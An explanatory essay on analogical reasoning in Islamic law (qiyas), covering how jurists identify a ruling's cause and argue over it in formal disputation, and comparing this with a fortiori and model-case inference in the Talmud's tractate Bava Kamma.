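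A jurist can reject a candidate cause on several grounds. The same ruling may apply where the candidate is absent, which shows that the ruling does not depend on it. The candidate may be a kind of feature that never matters in law, such as a person's height or colour. It may be unsuitable, or it may be present in a case where the ruling does not apply.

The method can give opposite results from the same list of candidates. In classical law, a father could contract a marriage for a young virgin daughter without her consent. No text or consensus identifies the cause, and the two obvious candidates are her youth and her virginity. Hanafis kept youth, since the law already makes youth the reason for guardianship over a child's property. Shafi'is kept virginity. The schools therefore agreed about the young daughter but disagreed about a grown woman who had never married. Her father could marry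 her off without her consent under the Shafi'i cause, but not under the Hanafi one.

Iqra Online adds, in support of the Hanafi side, that virginity cannot be the cause, because fathers have no such authority over some virgins. But a Shafi'i who believes that a father has authority over an adult virgin will not regard her as a counterexample, so the argument persuades only someone who already accepts those cases.

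Chellan overstates the divide between the schools when he writes that the Hanafis and Hanbalis completely rejected elimination, while most Shafi'is and Malikis accepted it. He describes Hanafis weighing the features of wheat and dismissing all but one, and the Mufti's office takes its definition of elimination from Ibn al-Najjar (d. 1564), a Hanbali. A Hanafi could, without contradiction, argue by elimination in practice but deny in theory that it is enough to prove a cause.

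### Co-variation and mere co-presence

Co-variation (*dawaran*) is a pattern in which a ruling applies when a feature is present and ceases to apply when the feature is absent. Grape juice, for example, is lawful when fresh, unlawful once it ferments and becomes intoxicating, and lawful again when it turns to vinegar. Since the liquid is otherwise much the same throughout, this pattern suggests that intoxication is the cause of the prohibition.

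Some theologians of the rationalist Mu'tazili school considered it decisive evidence of a cause when a feature and a ruling appear and disappear together. Most jurists thought this pattern made a cause probable, provided that no rival feature varied in the same way. Al-Ghazali, al-Amidi and Ibn al-Hajib held that it proves nothing by itself. In the case of wine, for example, a strong smell also develops as the juice ferments and fades as it becomes vinegar, so the pattern fits the smell as well as it fits intoxication. To choose between them, a jurist has to ask which one is suitable, meaning which one gives the law a reason to intervene.

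Co-presence (*tard*) is weaker still. The jurist shows only that the feature accompanies the ruling in the known cases, not that the ruling lapses without the feature or why the two are connected. The usual example is a parody. Oil does not remove ritual impurity, and nobody builds bridges over it. Nobody builds bridges over vinegar either, so vinegar does not remove impurity, unlike water, which people do build bridges over. According to Iqra Online, al-Ghazali thought that anyone who accepted such reasoning might as well abandon religion.

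Co-presence nevertheless had serious defenders, including al-Razi and al-Baydawi. Al-Razi compared it to seeing a judge's horse outside the sultan's palace, which is a good sign that the judge is inside even though the horse does not cause him to be there. His opponents replied that the argument was circular, because a feature accompanies the ruling in every case only if it does so in the disputed case too. Al-Razi's side answered that they were counting only the undisputed cases. This answers the objection, but the horse is a good sign only because observers know that judges ride to the places they visit, and they have no such knowledge about bridges. Al-Karkhi allowed co-presence in theoretical argument but not in legal opinions, and al-Dabusi dismissed the scholarship of anyone who relied on it.

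Jurists also used resemblance to look for the cause. It falls between suitability and co-presence because the way the law treats related features suggests that the shared property may be connected with a suitable one.

### Refining, extracting and verifying a cause

Theorists distinguished three tasks a jurist might face, depending on how much he could already learn from the text. They named each task for what the jurist does with the *manat*, the "peg" on which the ruling hangs.

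In *refinement* (*tanqih al-manat*), the text mixes the cause with incidental details, which the jurist removes. In *extraction* (*takhrij al-manat*), the text gives a ruling without stating its cause, so the jurist has to infer it, usually through suitability. In *verification* (*tahqiq al-manat*), the jurist knows the cause and only checks whether it is present in a new case. For example, the cause of the penalty for theft is well established, but jurists had to decide whether a man who steals shrouds from graves is a thief.

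The standard example of refinement is the hadith behind the king's penalty. A Bedouin confessed to Muhammad that he had slept with his wife during the daytime fast in Ramadan. Muhammad asked whether he could free a slave, then whether he could fast for two consecutive months, and then whether he could feed sixty poor people. The man said no each time, so Muhammad gave him some dates to donate to charity.

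A jurist begins by removing the details that plainly do not matter. The man was a Bedouin, but the duty to fast does not depend on tribe, so a townsman would owe the same expiation. The woman was his wife, but intercourse with anyone else would hardly be a lesser offence. It happened in a particular year, but the duty to fast returns every year. The jurist is left with a person who was obliged to fast and who deliberately had intercourse during the fast.

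The schools disagreed about whether to stop there. Shafi'is and Hanbalis stopped, so in their view only intercourse requires this heavy expiation. Someone who deliberately eats lunch in Ramadan has sinned and must make up the day, but he does not have to free a slave. Hanafis and Malikis removed one more detail. They held that the offence was deliberately violating the fast, and that intercourse was merely the way this man did it, much as a sword is only one means of committing murder. On this view, the man who eats lunch owes the expiation too.

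The other side answered that intercourse is relevant to the ruling because sexual desire, once aroused, is harder to resist than hunger, so the law has reason to attach a stronger deterrent to it. Both explanations fit the purposes of the law and are compatible with the hadith. Each detail that a jurist removes widens the rule, and the text does not indicate where he should stop.

How a jurist classified the task also affected what he was allowed to do. Al-Ghazali knew of nobody who disputed refinement, and he considered verification equally uncontroversial. Al-Abyari did not count refinement as qiyas, because a jurist who refines a cause is interpreting words already in the text. This helped the Hanafis, who did not allow qiyas to create new expiations but could say that they were only reading the hadith correctly. Al-Razi, however, thought refinement was elimination under another name.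 His critics replied that elimination depends on a closed list of candidates, whereas a jurist refining a cause only has to show that particular differences are irrelevant. The Mufti's office draws a different distinction, that refinement sorts features the text itself mentions. But the step from intercourse to any deliberate breaking of the fast goes beyond that, because the hadith does not mention eating.

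### The six commodities

The hadith on unequal exchange requires equal amounts when people trade gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates or salt for the same good, but it gives no reason for the rule. The literalist Zahiri school limited the rule to these six goods. The other schools agreed that it extends further, so each had to find the cause by extraction.

The schools agreed on one part of the cause, that the two goods must be of the same kind, but disagreed about the other. The Hanafis required that people customarily sell the good by volume or weight. The Shafi'is required that people eat it, and the Malikis that it be a food people store and live on. For gold and silver, however, the Shafi'is looked to their role in setting prices, and the Malikis generally agreed. The Hanbalis transmitted several answers from Ibn Hanbal. The best known matches the Hanafi one, while another requires a good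 to be both a food and something that people measure or weigh.

Each school had arguments against the others. Hanafis observed that the hadith requires "like for like", and that traders can tell whether amounts are equal only by measuring or weighing. Their cause also covers all six goods, whereas a cause based on food needs a separate explanation for gold and silver. The Hanafi jurist al-Marghinani (d. 1197) added that because food is a pressing need, a wise lawgiver would make it easier to trade, not harder.

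Shafi'is replied that measuring is how traders comply with the rule, so it cannot be the reason for it. They also had a hint in another hadith, where Muhammad says that food should be exchanged for food in equal amounts. The word "food" would be an odd choice if eating had nothing to do with the ruling. Hanafis could answer that people at the time often used the word for grain, which they sold by volume. Al-Marghinani's point can equally support the Shafi'i side, because the law may guard necessities more carefully.

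The Maliki argument rests on the number of examples. Ibn Rushd (d. 1198), a Maliki judge known in Europe as the philosopher Averroes, explains that if edibility alone were the cause, one food would have been enough to show it. The four foods must therefore represent different kinds of staple: wheat and barley stand for grains, dates for sweet foods that keep, and salt for whatever preserves or seasons a meal. Salt is the weak point because it is not itself a staple, so Malikis had to count it as an aid to staple food. A Shafi'i could reply that the need for this adjustment showed that the Malikis had identified the wrong cause.

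The table shows whether, under each cause, three goods that the hadith does not mention must be exchanged in equal amounts when traded for their own kind. It omits the rule on delayed delivery because that rule's cause may differ.

| School | Cause in the four foods | Cause in gold and silver | Rice | Apples | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Sold by volume or weight | Sold by weight | Yes | Only where people sell them by weight or volume | Yes |
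| Shafi'i | Eaten as food | Sets prices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maliki | Staple food that keeps | Sets prices | Yes | No | No |
| Hanbali (best-known view) | Sold by volume or weight | Sold by weight | Yes | Only where people sell them by weight or volume | Yes |
| Zahiri | None; the rule stops at the six goods | None | No | No | No |

All five schools give the same ruling on each of the six goods in the hadith, so a jurist cannot tell from those goods alone which school is right. Wheat, barley, dates and salt, for example, are all eaten, stored and sold by volume, so they don't reveal which of these features matter. A seventh good would not necessarily have helped. If the hadith had also listed rice, only the Zahiris would have had to change their rule. Apples or iron would have been far more informative, because the proposed causes give different results for them.

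Once a school has chosen a cause, it must also apply the rule wherever that cause is present. In *Shifāʾ al-ghalīl*, al-Ghazali discusses an opponent who accepts that measure is the cause in wheat and that merchants measure gypsum, but still asks why measure should matter in gypsum. Al-Ghazali answers that allowing this question would put an end to qiyas altogether. If measure is the cause, the rule covers building materials too, even if they may seem strange beside a list of foods.

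### Whether the list of candidates is complete

Elimination works only if the true cause is on the list. If it is not, a jurist can correctly reject all but one candidate and still be wrong. In al-Shawkani's worked example, the list for wheat has three features: it is measured, it is eaten and it has taste. He concludes that the cause is that it is measured. Al-Razi's list also includes a fourth feature, that wheat is property, and he concludes that the cause is that it is eaten. Neither list includes the feature the Malikis use, that wheat can be stored.

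Jurists discussed this problem of how to show that a list is complete. A common answer was that a competent jurist may say that he has searched thoroughly and found no further candidates, and challenge his opponent to name one. The theorist al-Isfahani objected that one man's failure to find something does not oblige another to believe it is not there. Ibn Burhan (d. 1124) distinguished between the search of a fully qualified jurist and that of anyone else. Al-Amidi took a middle position, holding that when the elimination is only probable, the jurist may act on the result himself but cannot use it to refute an opponent.

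Al-Amidi's position seems the most reasonable, and a small calculation supports it. Suppose a jurist lists four candidates and gives each a 20% chance of being the cause, which leaves 20% for something he has not thought of. He then disproves three of them with evidence that has no bearing on the fourth or on the unknown cause. The two remaining possibilities are still equally likely, so he should give the surviving candidate a 50% chance. He began 80% confident that his list contained the cause and should now be only 50% confident, even though he made no mistake in eliminating candidates. A more thorough search or direct evidence for the surviving candidate would help.

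The list also has to include combinations. Al-Hindi allowed elimination only if jurists already agreed that the cause was not a compound of several features, and he gave the exchange of wheat as a case where it might be one. This condition is demanding because four features give only four candidates if the cause is a single feature, but fifteen if it can also be a combination. The Hanbali view that a good must be both a food and something that people measure or weigh is one such combination. A jurist who tests "food" and "measured" separately, assuming that one of them must be the cause, will never consider it.

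Ibn al-Munayyir (d. 1284), a Maliki, doubted that elimination could establish a cause even from a good list of candidates. He argued that if the remaining candidate is suitable, its suitability is what supports it, and if it is not, the failure of its rivals gives no reason to believe in it. He probably underrated the method, because eliminating a strong rival does make the remaining candidate more likely. But his objection applies well to the six commodities, where every school rejected the others' causes and still had to explain why measuring, eating or storing should be legally relevant.

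## How a proposed cause is attacked and defended

A jurist who had settled on an effective cause had to defend it against scholars who preferred another. They debated in *jadal*, a formal disputation in which a questioner tried to overturn a respondent's opinion. Al-Shirazi and al-Juwayni both wrote manuals on *jadal*. Siddiqui (2019), in *Jadal and Qiyās in the Fifth/Eleventh Century*, reports that objections to analogies take up almost half of al-Juwayni's manual.

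The questioner asks for the respondent's ruling and then for his evidence. He then attacks that evidence and finally argues for a ruling of his own. Each objection must suit the kind of evidence offered. For example, if the respondent cites a verse, the questioner may object that a later revelation cancelled it, but he cannot make this objection to an analogy.

The respondent loses if he contradicts himself, grants something that undoes his ruling, or has no reply left. If the questioner runs out of objections first, the ruling stands. Scholars were supposed to concede to a better argument, and modern historians treat the willingness to do so as the difference between jadal and verbal trickery.

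Historians disagree about where the practice came from. Wael Hallaq traces the manuals to Greek works translated into Arabic in the ninth century, and Larry Miller traces them to debates among Muslim theologians. Walter Young finds the same kind of argument already in al-Shafi'i's writing on disagreements between Iraqi jurists. These accounts are partly compatible, since jurists could have argued this way long before anyone wrote a manual.

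### The main objections

The simplest objection is to deny a premise, which the respondent must then support. The claim about the cause is usually the hardest to support, and he has to establish it by one of the accepted methods.

In the inconsistency objection (*naqd*), the questioner cites a case where the proposed cause is present but the ruling is absent. Rahman and Iqbal take an example from al-Shirazi. A respondent says that the saliva of beasts of prey is impure because they have canine teeth, as pigs do. The questioner answers that cats have canine teeth and their saliva is pure. Rahman and Iqbal classify this example separately, as *fasad al-wad'*, because the sources give cats the exact opposite ruling. The respondent can deny that the cause is present in the counterexample, deny that the ruling is absent, or claim an exception. He can also narrow the cause, but then he is defending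 a different one. The questioner needs evidence that the ruling does not apply, so he cannot use a case on which nobody has ruled as a counterexample.

A related objection, *kasr* ("breaking"), is that the proposed cause treats alike cases that the law treats differently. Suppose a respondent argues that a contract is void if one party has no access to what he is contracting for. The questioner replies that a couple who have never met can validly marry. The respondent may limit his cause to sales, but then he has to explain why it matters that the contract is a sale.

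Lack of effect (*'adam al-ta'thir*) is the opposite objection, that the ruling holds even without the feature. If someone says that wine is unlawful because it is intoxicating and red, the questioner points out that white wine is unlawful too, and the respondent has to drop redness. In other cases the respondent can keep the feature by replying that a ruling can have more than one cause. For example, sleep and urination both end ritual purity, so the fact that a person can lose purity while awake does not show that sleep has no effect.

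In a reversal (*qalb*), the questioner keeps the respondent's base case and cause but draws a conclusion against him. Hanafis held that a person washing for prayer must wipe at least a quarter of his head, while Shafi'is thought the slightest wipe was enough. A Hanafi could argue that the head, like the face, is a part of the body that people wash or wipe before prayer, so the slightest wipe cannot be enough. A Shafi'i could reply that, since the head is like the face, the required amount cannot be a quarter. The respondent then has to show that the shared feature supports his conclusion and not the reversed one. Neither side can easily do so here, because the whole face must be washed. The comparison best supports the Malikis, who required wiping the whole head.

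A questioner alleges a difference (*farq*) by naming something that separates the two cases and claiming that the ruling depends on it. The rabbis had a similar objection, the refutation (*pircha*). The usual reply is that the difference is unrelated to the cause.

Finally, the questioner may offer a rival cause (*mu'arada*). Rahman and Iqbal illustrate this with a respondent who says that wine is unlawful because it contains something that produces euphoria. The questioner replies that nutmeg does too, yet people may eat it. He proposes instead that wine is unlawful because normal consumption releases a harmful amount of the substance. (Rahman and Iqbal admit that the sources do not mention nutmeg, which stands in for a case that they do mention.) The respondent can raise any of the same objections against the rival cause. He can also accept it and keep his ruling by showing that it is present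 in the new case, as it is in date wine.

### Whether a cause survives an exception

The inconsistency objection raised a further problem because the law itself sometimes makes exceptions. Although Muhammad told people not to trade fresh dates for dried ones, he allowed *araya*, in which someone trades dried dates for fresh ones still on the palm. An experienced person estimates how much the fresh dates will come to when dry, and the buyer gives that amount in dried dates. The permission covers up to about five camel-loads. Some reports connect it with poor families who had dried dates but no money and wanted fresh fruit.

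An estimate is inexact, so the two amounts may be unequal. Yet dates have every feature that the schools proposed as the cause of the rule on the four foods.

Some jurists, including the Hanafi al-Sarakhsi (d. around 1090) and many Shafi'is, held that an exception refutes a proposed cause. In their view, a ruling applies wherever its cause occurs. If a feature is present and the ruling is not, the feature alone was never the cause, and the jurist has described the cause incompletely. They also argued that allowing exceptions would make disputation pointless, because a respondent could answer every counterexample by calling it an exception. For example, someone who claimed that drinks are unlawful because they are red could make an exception for pomegranate juice.

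Other jurists, including al-Dabusi, held that a cause may be restricted (*takhsis al-illa*). They argued that a legal cause is a sign God has attached to a ruling, and does not produce the ruling as fire produces heat. A sign can be reliable without being infallible, as dark clouds are a sign of rain even though it sometimes stays dry. They also compared causes with general statements in the Qur'an, which jurists still apply to the remaining cases after a more specific text excludes some.

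Al-Baydawi argued that the araya permission counts equally against food, measure and storage as causes of the ban, so if it refuted one it would refute them all. But jurists agreed that the ban has a cause, and he considered their agreement stronger evidence than the counterexample. His argument assumes that the true cause is one the schools proposed, since a cause that nobody had thought of might be absent from araya.

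Hanafis could avoid the problem because they did not regard araya as a sale. On their reading, a man gives someone the fruit of one of his palms, then decides he doesn't want a visitor in his orchard and gives the recipient dried dates instead. He has replaced one gift with another, so the rule on exchange does not apply.

The two sides often reach the same rulings. One says that food must be exchanged in equal amounts unless the exchange is an araya, and the other says that the cause of this requirement is food exchanged outside an araya. They differ over the burden of proof when nobody knows whether an exemption covers a new kind of exchange. If the absence of an exemption is part of the cause, a jurist must establish that absence before he extends the ban on unequal exchange. If exemptions only restrict the cause, he may extend the ban now and withdraw it if someone finds an exemption.

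In *Rational Force of Analogy/Qiyās in Law*, Komath (2025) describes a similar disagreement in modern theory. In the legal philosopher Scott Brewer's model, a judge finds the rule that best explains the earlier cases, tests it, and deduces the answer from it. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, objects that legal analogies are *defeasible*, meaning that they give good reasons for a conclusion that new information can still overturn. For example, we conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, but withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Komath argues that al-Ghazali's account of analogy combines elements of both models.

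Restriction seems the more workable view, as long as the respondent has independent evidence for the exception. Al-Ghazali accepted exceptions that a text clearly sets apart from the rule, which includes araya but not pomegranate juice. Cats may also qualify, since the reason stated in the hadith that declares them clean is that they go around among people. A respondent who accepts restriction can therefore keep canine teeth as his cause and say that cats' saliva would be impure if they did not go around among people.

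### Al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi on the direction of prayer

Al-Shirazi, who headed the Nizamiyya college in Baghdad, visited Nishapur in the last year of his life. Al-Juwayni headed the Nizamiyya college there. The historian al-Subki (d. 1370) preserved two debates between them, which Siddiqui translates. Both men belonged to the Shafi'i school of law.

The first question was about a man who works out the direction of prayer as well as he can, prays, and later becomes certain he was wrong. Al-Juwayni said he must pray again, as he would if he had mistaken the time. The base case is a mistake about the time, and the proposed cause is certainty that one of the conditions of prayer was not met.

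Al-Shirazi replied that direction and time are not comparable, because the law treats direction as the lighter requirement. A traveller may ignore direction in voluntary prayers, but he must observe the set time of those that have one. In battle, soldiers may face any direction even in obligatory prayers, but they must still pray on time.

Al-Juwayni answered that two cases need to share only the cause. If they had to match in every respect, no analogy would be possible, since any two things differ somehow. He also denied that the requirement of direction is lighter than that of time. People sometimes combine two prayers, which moves one of them out of its normal time. And an obligatory prayer said too early counts as a voluntary one, but a prayer said in the wrong direction does not count at all.

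Al-Shirazi insisted that the base case must be a true parallel (*nazir*) of the new one. Because the exemptions for time and direction differ, he held that the two were not parallel and did not grant that they shared a cause. He then turned al-Juwayni's argument against him, saying that if two cases had to differ in everything before anyone could distinguish them, no one could ever allege a difference. He also said that combining prayers was a custom of the pilgrimage, not a concession, and that a prayer said too early counts as voluntary only because voluntary prayers are allowed at that time.

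Al-Juwayni called the challenge to his cause one of the best questions a disputant can ask, but said that al-Shirazi should have asked it openly at the start and was now too late. Anyone who alleges a difference must also state it, prove it, and show that it matters in the base case. Al-Juwayni then distinguished soldiers, who ignore direction because they cannot do otherwise, from the man in the question, who was merely unsure. The law makes the same distinction for impurity. An incontinent man may pray although he is impure, but someone who thinks he is pure and then discovers an impurity must pray again. Al-Juwayni added that soldiers might be killed if they had to face Mecca, but they can pray on time while fighting.

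Al-Shirazi said that he had been free either to demand proof of the cause or to show that it was invalid. He also rejected the explanation about soldiers, because danger would equally justify postponing the prayer until the fighting ended. The law lets them face another direction but not delay, so direction is the lighter requirement, and uncertainty can excuse a mistake about it. The record ends without a concession.

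Al-Juwayni seems to have had the better argument. His example of impurity is a third condition of prayer that follows the rule he proposed, so it supports his cause directly. Al-Shirazi showed that people are allowed to knowingly ignore direction more often than time, but not that this decides what happens after an honest mistake. Siddiqui also notes that al-Shirazi's own theory requires a parallel only in one form of qiyas by indication, not in qiyas by cause. Al-Shirazi has the last word, but this may mean little, since the text comes from one of his disciples, who said he had copied it from al-Shirazi.

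Al-Subki was puzzled that both men discussed combined prayers only as part of the pilgrimage. Travellers may also combine prayers on other journeys, where the purpose is plainly to make things easier. Al-Juwayni could have used this example to answer the claim that combining prayers is only a custom.

### Their debate on a daughter's consent

The second debate was over whether youth or virginity gives a father the power to contract his daughter's marriage without her consent. Al-Shirazi defended the Shafi'i answer, virginity. An unnamed questioner objected that he had restated the case as its own cause. Al-Shirazi replied that the case was about an adult virgin, whereas virginity as a cause also covers minors.

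Asked for proof, he cited a hadith: a woman who has been married before has more right over herself than her guardian has, while a virgin should be asked for her permission, and her silence counts as permission. Al-Juwayni proposed that the hadith is only about how the two women consent, one aloud and the other by silence. He argued that a woman needs a guardian because she is young or insane, so a sane adult does not need one. He added that the hadith refers to guardians in general, although only fathers and grandfathers can compel a marriage, so it is probably not about compulsion.

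Al-Shirazi answered that when a text attaches a ruling to a feature, that feature is the cause, and that an analogy must yield to a clear text. Al-Juwayni replied that the text could not be so clear, since he had just given another reading of it himself. He also argued that a feature in a text is the cause only if it is suitable, as theft is for its penalty, and he saw no such fit here. Al-Shirazi said that God decides what counts as a cause. He rejected al-Juwayni's reading because Arabic usage did not support it, saying that people call a dull man a donkey but not a mule.

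At the end of the debate, al-Juwayni conceded that the text removes the need for a virgin's spoken consent, and al-Shirazi claimed this as proof of his position. But the concession covers only spoken consent. A woman whose silence counts as permission may still be able to refuse, and the hadith says she should be asked. Siddiqui points out that al-Juwayni's own legal manual gives the standard Shafi'i rule. Either al-Juwayni really disagreed with his school during the debate, or he was arguing the other side as an exercise.

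### Qiyas as a game between two players

Rahman and Iqbal reconstruct qiyas as a game with fixed rules. They use dialogical logic, which explains the meaning of a statement by how one player may challenge it and how the other may defend it. The Proponent has the respondent's role and the Opponent has the questioner's. In their simplest example, the Proponent argues that reading someone else's mail without permission is unlawful:

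1. The Proponent states this ruling, and the Opponent asks why.
2. The Proponent asks whether entering someone's house without permission is unlawful. The Opponent must say yes, because Qur'an 24:27 forbids it.
3. The Opponent agrees that entering the house violates privacy.
4. The Proponent claims that this is the cause. Asked for proof, he cites the hadith that people must ask permission because of what they might see.
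5. The Opponent accepts the general rule that whatever violates privacy is unlawful.
6. The Opponent agrees that reading the mail violates privacy, and therefore has to agree that it is unlawful.
7. The Proponent answers the original "why?" by pointing out that the Opponent has now said so himself.

A player wins by making the last permitted move. The Proponent may rely only on the sources, on plain facts and on what the Opponent has granted. Each player sets a limit on how often he will challenge the same move, so the game has to end. An objection to the cause opens a smaller game inside the main one, in which the Proponent has to defend his general rule against the Opponent's counterexample. If he loses, he must find another cause or withdraw his ruling.

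The reconstruction makes it clear who has to prove what at each step, and which part of the rule each objection attacks. In its full form, the general rule has two halves:

- Whatever has cause C has ruling R.
- Whatever lacks cause C does not have ruling R.

The objection of inconsistency challenges the upper half, the claim that R holds whenever C is present. The objection of lack of effect challenges the lower half, the claim that R does not hold without C. Like the negative form of qiyas, the lower half requires C to be the only cause of R. A jurist who accepts that one ruling can have several causes would have to drop the lower half, and a case where R holds without C would then no longer refute him.

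The rules also assume that a cause cannot have exceptions, which jurists disputed. Once the Opponent produces a counterexample from the sources, the Proponent has no reply unless the source is wrong. In the game about canine teeth he gives up, although a jurist who accepted restriction could argue that cats are an exception. The rules have no separate move for alleging a difference, so al-Shirazi would have had to present the lightness of direction as part of a rival cause.

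Rahman and Iqbal do not claim to describe how disputations actually went. The published version of their study, *Unfolding Parallel Reasoning in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2018), covers only qiyas by cause. *Inferences by Parallel Reasoning in Islamic Jurisprudence*, by Rahman, Iqbal and Soufi, applies the approach to the different forms of qiyas.

The players still need a jurist's knowledge to choose a base case and think of a plausible cause. The rules help somewhat in choosing between two causes, since a rival must be more specific than the cause it replaces. But "intoxicating and red" is more specific than "intoxicating", and it is a worse cause. Rahman and Iqbal therefore also require the rival to pass the tests of effect, presence and absence. To apply those tests, a jurist must already know the rulings in other cases.

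The game also assumes that the players have already settled whether a source is authentic and what it means. Al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi, however, spent most of their second debate on the meaning of a single hadith.

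## How the Talmud draws rulings from model cases

The rabbis of the Talmud also argued by claim and objection. Some of their clearest arguments from one case to another are in Bava Kamma ("First Gate"), the tractate on injury and loss, which Kirzner translates with notes in *Baba Kamma*.

An ox can do damage in three ways, each named after a part of its body. *Horn* is damage the animal means to do, such as goring. *Tooth* is damage it does for its own pleasure, such as eating someone's crops. *Foot* is damage it does in the ordinary course of walking, such as trampling pots. Each category also covers damage done with other parts of the body. An ox that bites another animal does horn damage, because it gets no pleasure from the bite. An ox that knocks down a wall by rubbing against it does tooth damage, because it enjoys the rubbing. Kicking is also horn damage, because oxen often trample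 things but seldom kick.

The classification decides how much the owner pays:

| Kind of damage | On public ground | On the injured party's property |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth and foot | Nothing | Full damages |
| Horn, by an ox not yet forewarned | Half damages | Disputed |

An ox is *tam* ("innocuous") until it has gored three times and its owner has received warnings. During this period the victim can collect only half the damage, and only from the value of the ox. After that the ox is *mu'ad* ("forewarned"), and its owner pays in full from his general property.

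### The goring ox and the a fortiori inference

Mishnah Bava Kamma 2:5 deals with the disputed entry in the table. Rabbi Tarfon, who taught around the end of the first century, held that the owner must pay in full. His colleagues, whom the Mishnah calls the Sages, held that he pays half. Rabbi Tarfon argued by *kal va-chomer*, the a fortiori inference, and began by comparing the two places:

1. For tooth and foot, the owner pays nothing on public ground but pays in full on the injured party's property.
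2. The law is therefore stricter about damage on the injured party's property.
3. For horn, the owner already pays half on public ground.
4. On the injured party's property he should therefore pay more than half, which means in full, because the law has no amount in between.

The Sages answered with a rule known as *dayyo*, "it is enough". It is enough for the conclusion of such an inference to be like the case it came from. Rabbi Tarfon had started from horn on public ground, where the owner pays half, so he could not conclude that the owner pays more than half elsewhere.

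Rabbi Tarfon then rearranged the same three rulings and compared the kinds of damage:

1. On public ground, the owner pays half for horn and nothing for tooth and foot.
2. The law is therefore stricter about horn.
3. On the injured party's property, the owner pays in full for tooth and foot.
4. He should therefore pay at least as much there for horn.

This version seems to satisfy dayyo, because it starts from a full payment and ends with one. Avi Sion, in *Logic in the Talmud*, calls it a brilliant move. But the Sages repeated their answer in the same words, so Sion considers whether they misheard the argument or a scribe copied the wrong reply. A better explanation, from Hadran's annotated translation *Bava Kamma 25*, is that Rabbi Tarfon's argument still depends on a half payment, because he knows that horn is the more serious kind only from the half payment its owner owes on public ground.

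If horn is at least as grave as tooth and foot everywhere, full payment follows, so logic alone does not support the Sages here. They had to either treat dayyo as a legal limit on any argument that relies on the half payment or doubt that horn is always at least as grave.

That doubt is well founded. Horn is graver because the ox means to do harm, but lighter because the owner has less reason to expect a first goring than the eating and trampling that every ox does. According to Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15*, Rav Papa, a Babylonian sage, explained that the owner owes the full amount, but the Torah halves it because he had no warning. (Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, considered the half payment a penalty.) On Rav Papa's view, the Sages' ruling makes sense even without dayyo, because an owner has no more warning of a first goring in his neighbour's yard than of one in the street, though the Mishnah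 does not give this reason.

### How much the inference can prove

The rabbis traced dayyo to the Torah. In Numbers 12, Miriam speaks against Moses, and God strikes her with a skin disease. God tells Moses that she must stay outside the camp for seven days, because she would be in disgrace that long if her father had spat in her face. The rabbis read this as an a fortiori argument. A rebuke from God is graver than one from a father, so they expected fourteen days. Since the verse says seven, they concluded that the graver case gets only the penalty of the lighter one.

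If dayyo comes from the Torah, Rabbi Tarfon could hardly reject it. According to the Gemara, he accepted it except where it would leave the inference with nothing to add. For Miriam, the inference yields fourteen days and dayyo removes seven, leaving seven that nobody would know about without the inference. For the goring ox, the Torah already gives half damages, so the inference can add only the other half, and dayyo would remove all of it.

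The Sages replied that the verse states Miriam's seven days outright, so in her case too dayyo kept the inference from adding anything. Rabbi Tarfon held that the same words were needed to establish dayyo itself.

The Gemara also discusses whether any sage rejected dayyo altogether. One possible example is a ruling that a mat stays impure for seven days after contact with a corpse, although the ruling seems to be inferred from an impurity that ends at nightfall. Abaye, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, reconciled the ruling with dayyo by splitting the derivation into two linked inferences, though there were limits on linking inferences this way.

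The number fourteen is harder to explain than seven, because God's honour is not obviously worth exactly twice a father's. Ohr Somayach's *Zevachim 65* reports two explanations, both of which take the number from outside the a fortiori argument. One is that the offence deserves double. The other, from a medieval commentator, is that Miriam's exclusion should have lasted for ever, but the longest quarantine the Torah sets for skin disease is two periods of seven days.

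Sion makes the same point formally. From "P is graver than Q" and "Q deserves seven days", it follows only that P deserves seven days too. To get a larger number, a jurist needs a third premise, that the penalty rises with the gravity of the offence. Sion gives the example of a buyer who knows that one product costs more than another that sells for $1,000. The buyer can infer that it costs at least $1,000, but needs the price list to learn that it costs $1,250. Sion therefore rejects the Gemara's assumption that the argument naturally yields fourteen days before dayyo reduces the number.

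Wiseman, in *A Contemporary Examination of the A Fortiori Argument Involving Jewish Traditions*, allows more room for larger amounts. The scholar Hyam Maccoby held that only the original amount is ever correct, a position Wiseman considers extreme. Wiseman treats an equal amount as one possible ratio and argues that a jurist must set the amount in a separate decision that takes account of the facts.

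Both accounts imply that a comparison of gravity sets a minimum. It shows that the owner of the goring ox owes at least half, but not whether he owes more. The Sages made this minimum the ruling. This is a cautious choice, because a defendant then never pays more by inference than a known ruling already requires.

### Refuting an a fortiori inference

Sefaria describes kal va-chomer as logically necessary, unlike arguments from shared wording, but this is true only once both sides accept the ranking of the two cases. Rabbi Tarfon's claim that the law is stricter on the injured party's property generalises from tooth and foot, and another kind of damage might not follow the pattern. An opponent can therefore offer a refutation (*pircha*) by showing that the supposedly lighter case is graver in some respect, or by finding a case where the ranking fails.

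The Gemara (4a) considers an argument of this kind about horn. The owner is liable for tooth, where the ox does not mean to do harm, so he should surely be liable for horn, where it does. If so, the Torah need not have mentioned horn separately. The reply is that someone might compare the ox to a slave. A slave can also mean to do harm, yet his master does not pay for the damage.

Rav Ashi, one of the last great sages of the Babylonian Talmud, answered that the master's exemption has a special reason. A slave with a grudge could otherwise burn a neighbour's crops every day and ruin his master. An ox cannot plot against its owner, so the exemption for slaves does not weaken the argument about horn. But Rav Ashi had to explain the exemption before he could set it aside, which would be unnecessary if the inference were purely logical. The rabbis were wary enough of such inferences that a separate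 rule barred courts from punishing on the basis of one.

### The heads of damage and the model case

*Binyan av*, the inference from a model case, does not require ranking cases. The rabbis' main example is the list in Mishnah Bava Kamma 1:1, which names four principal categories, or "fathers", of damage: the ox, the pit, the *mav'eh* and fire. In the third century, the Babylonian sages Rav and Samuel already disagreed about what *mav'eh* meant. Rav took it to mean a person who does damage, and Samuel took it to mean an animal's tooth.

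The Mishnah then lists differences among the four. The ox is not like the mav'eh, and neither is like fire, which is not alive. These three move about and do damage, unlike the pit, which stays where it is. But all four tend to do damage, and someone is responsible for guarding them, so that person must pay for the damage they cause.

The simplest binyan av uses one model. For example, tooth (damage an animal does by eating) is the model for an ox that damages a wall by rubbing against it. In both cases the animal enjoys doing the damage, belongs to someone and is under his control, so the same law applies. Sion (2023) shows in *The Logic of Analogy* that such an argument depends on an unstated general rule, as a qiyas by cause does. It is reasonable to assume the rule until someone finds a counterexample.

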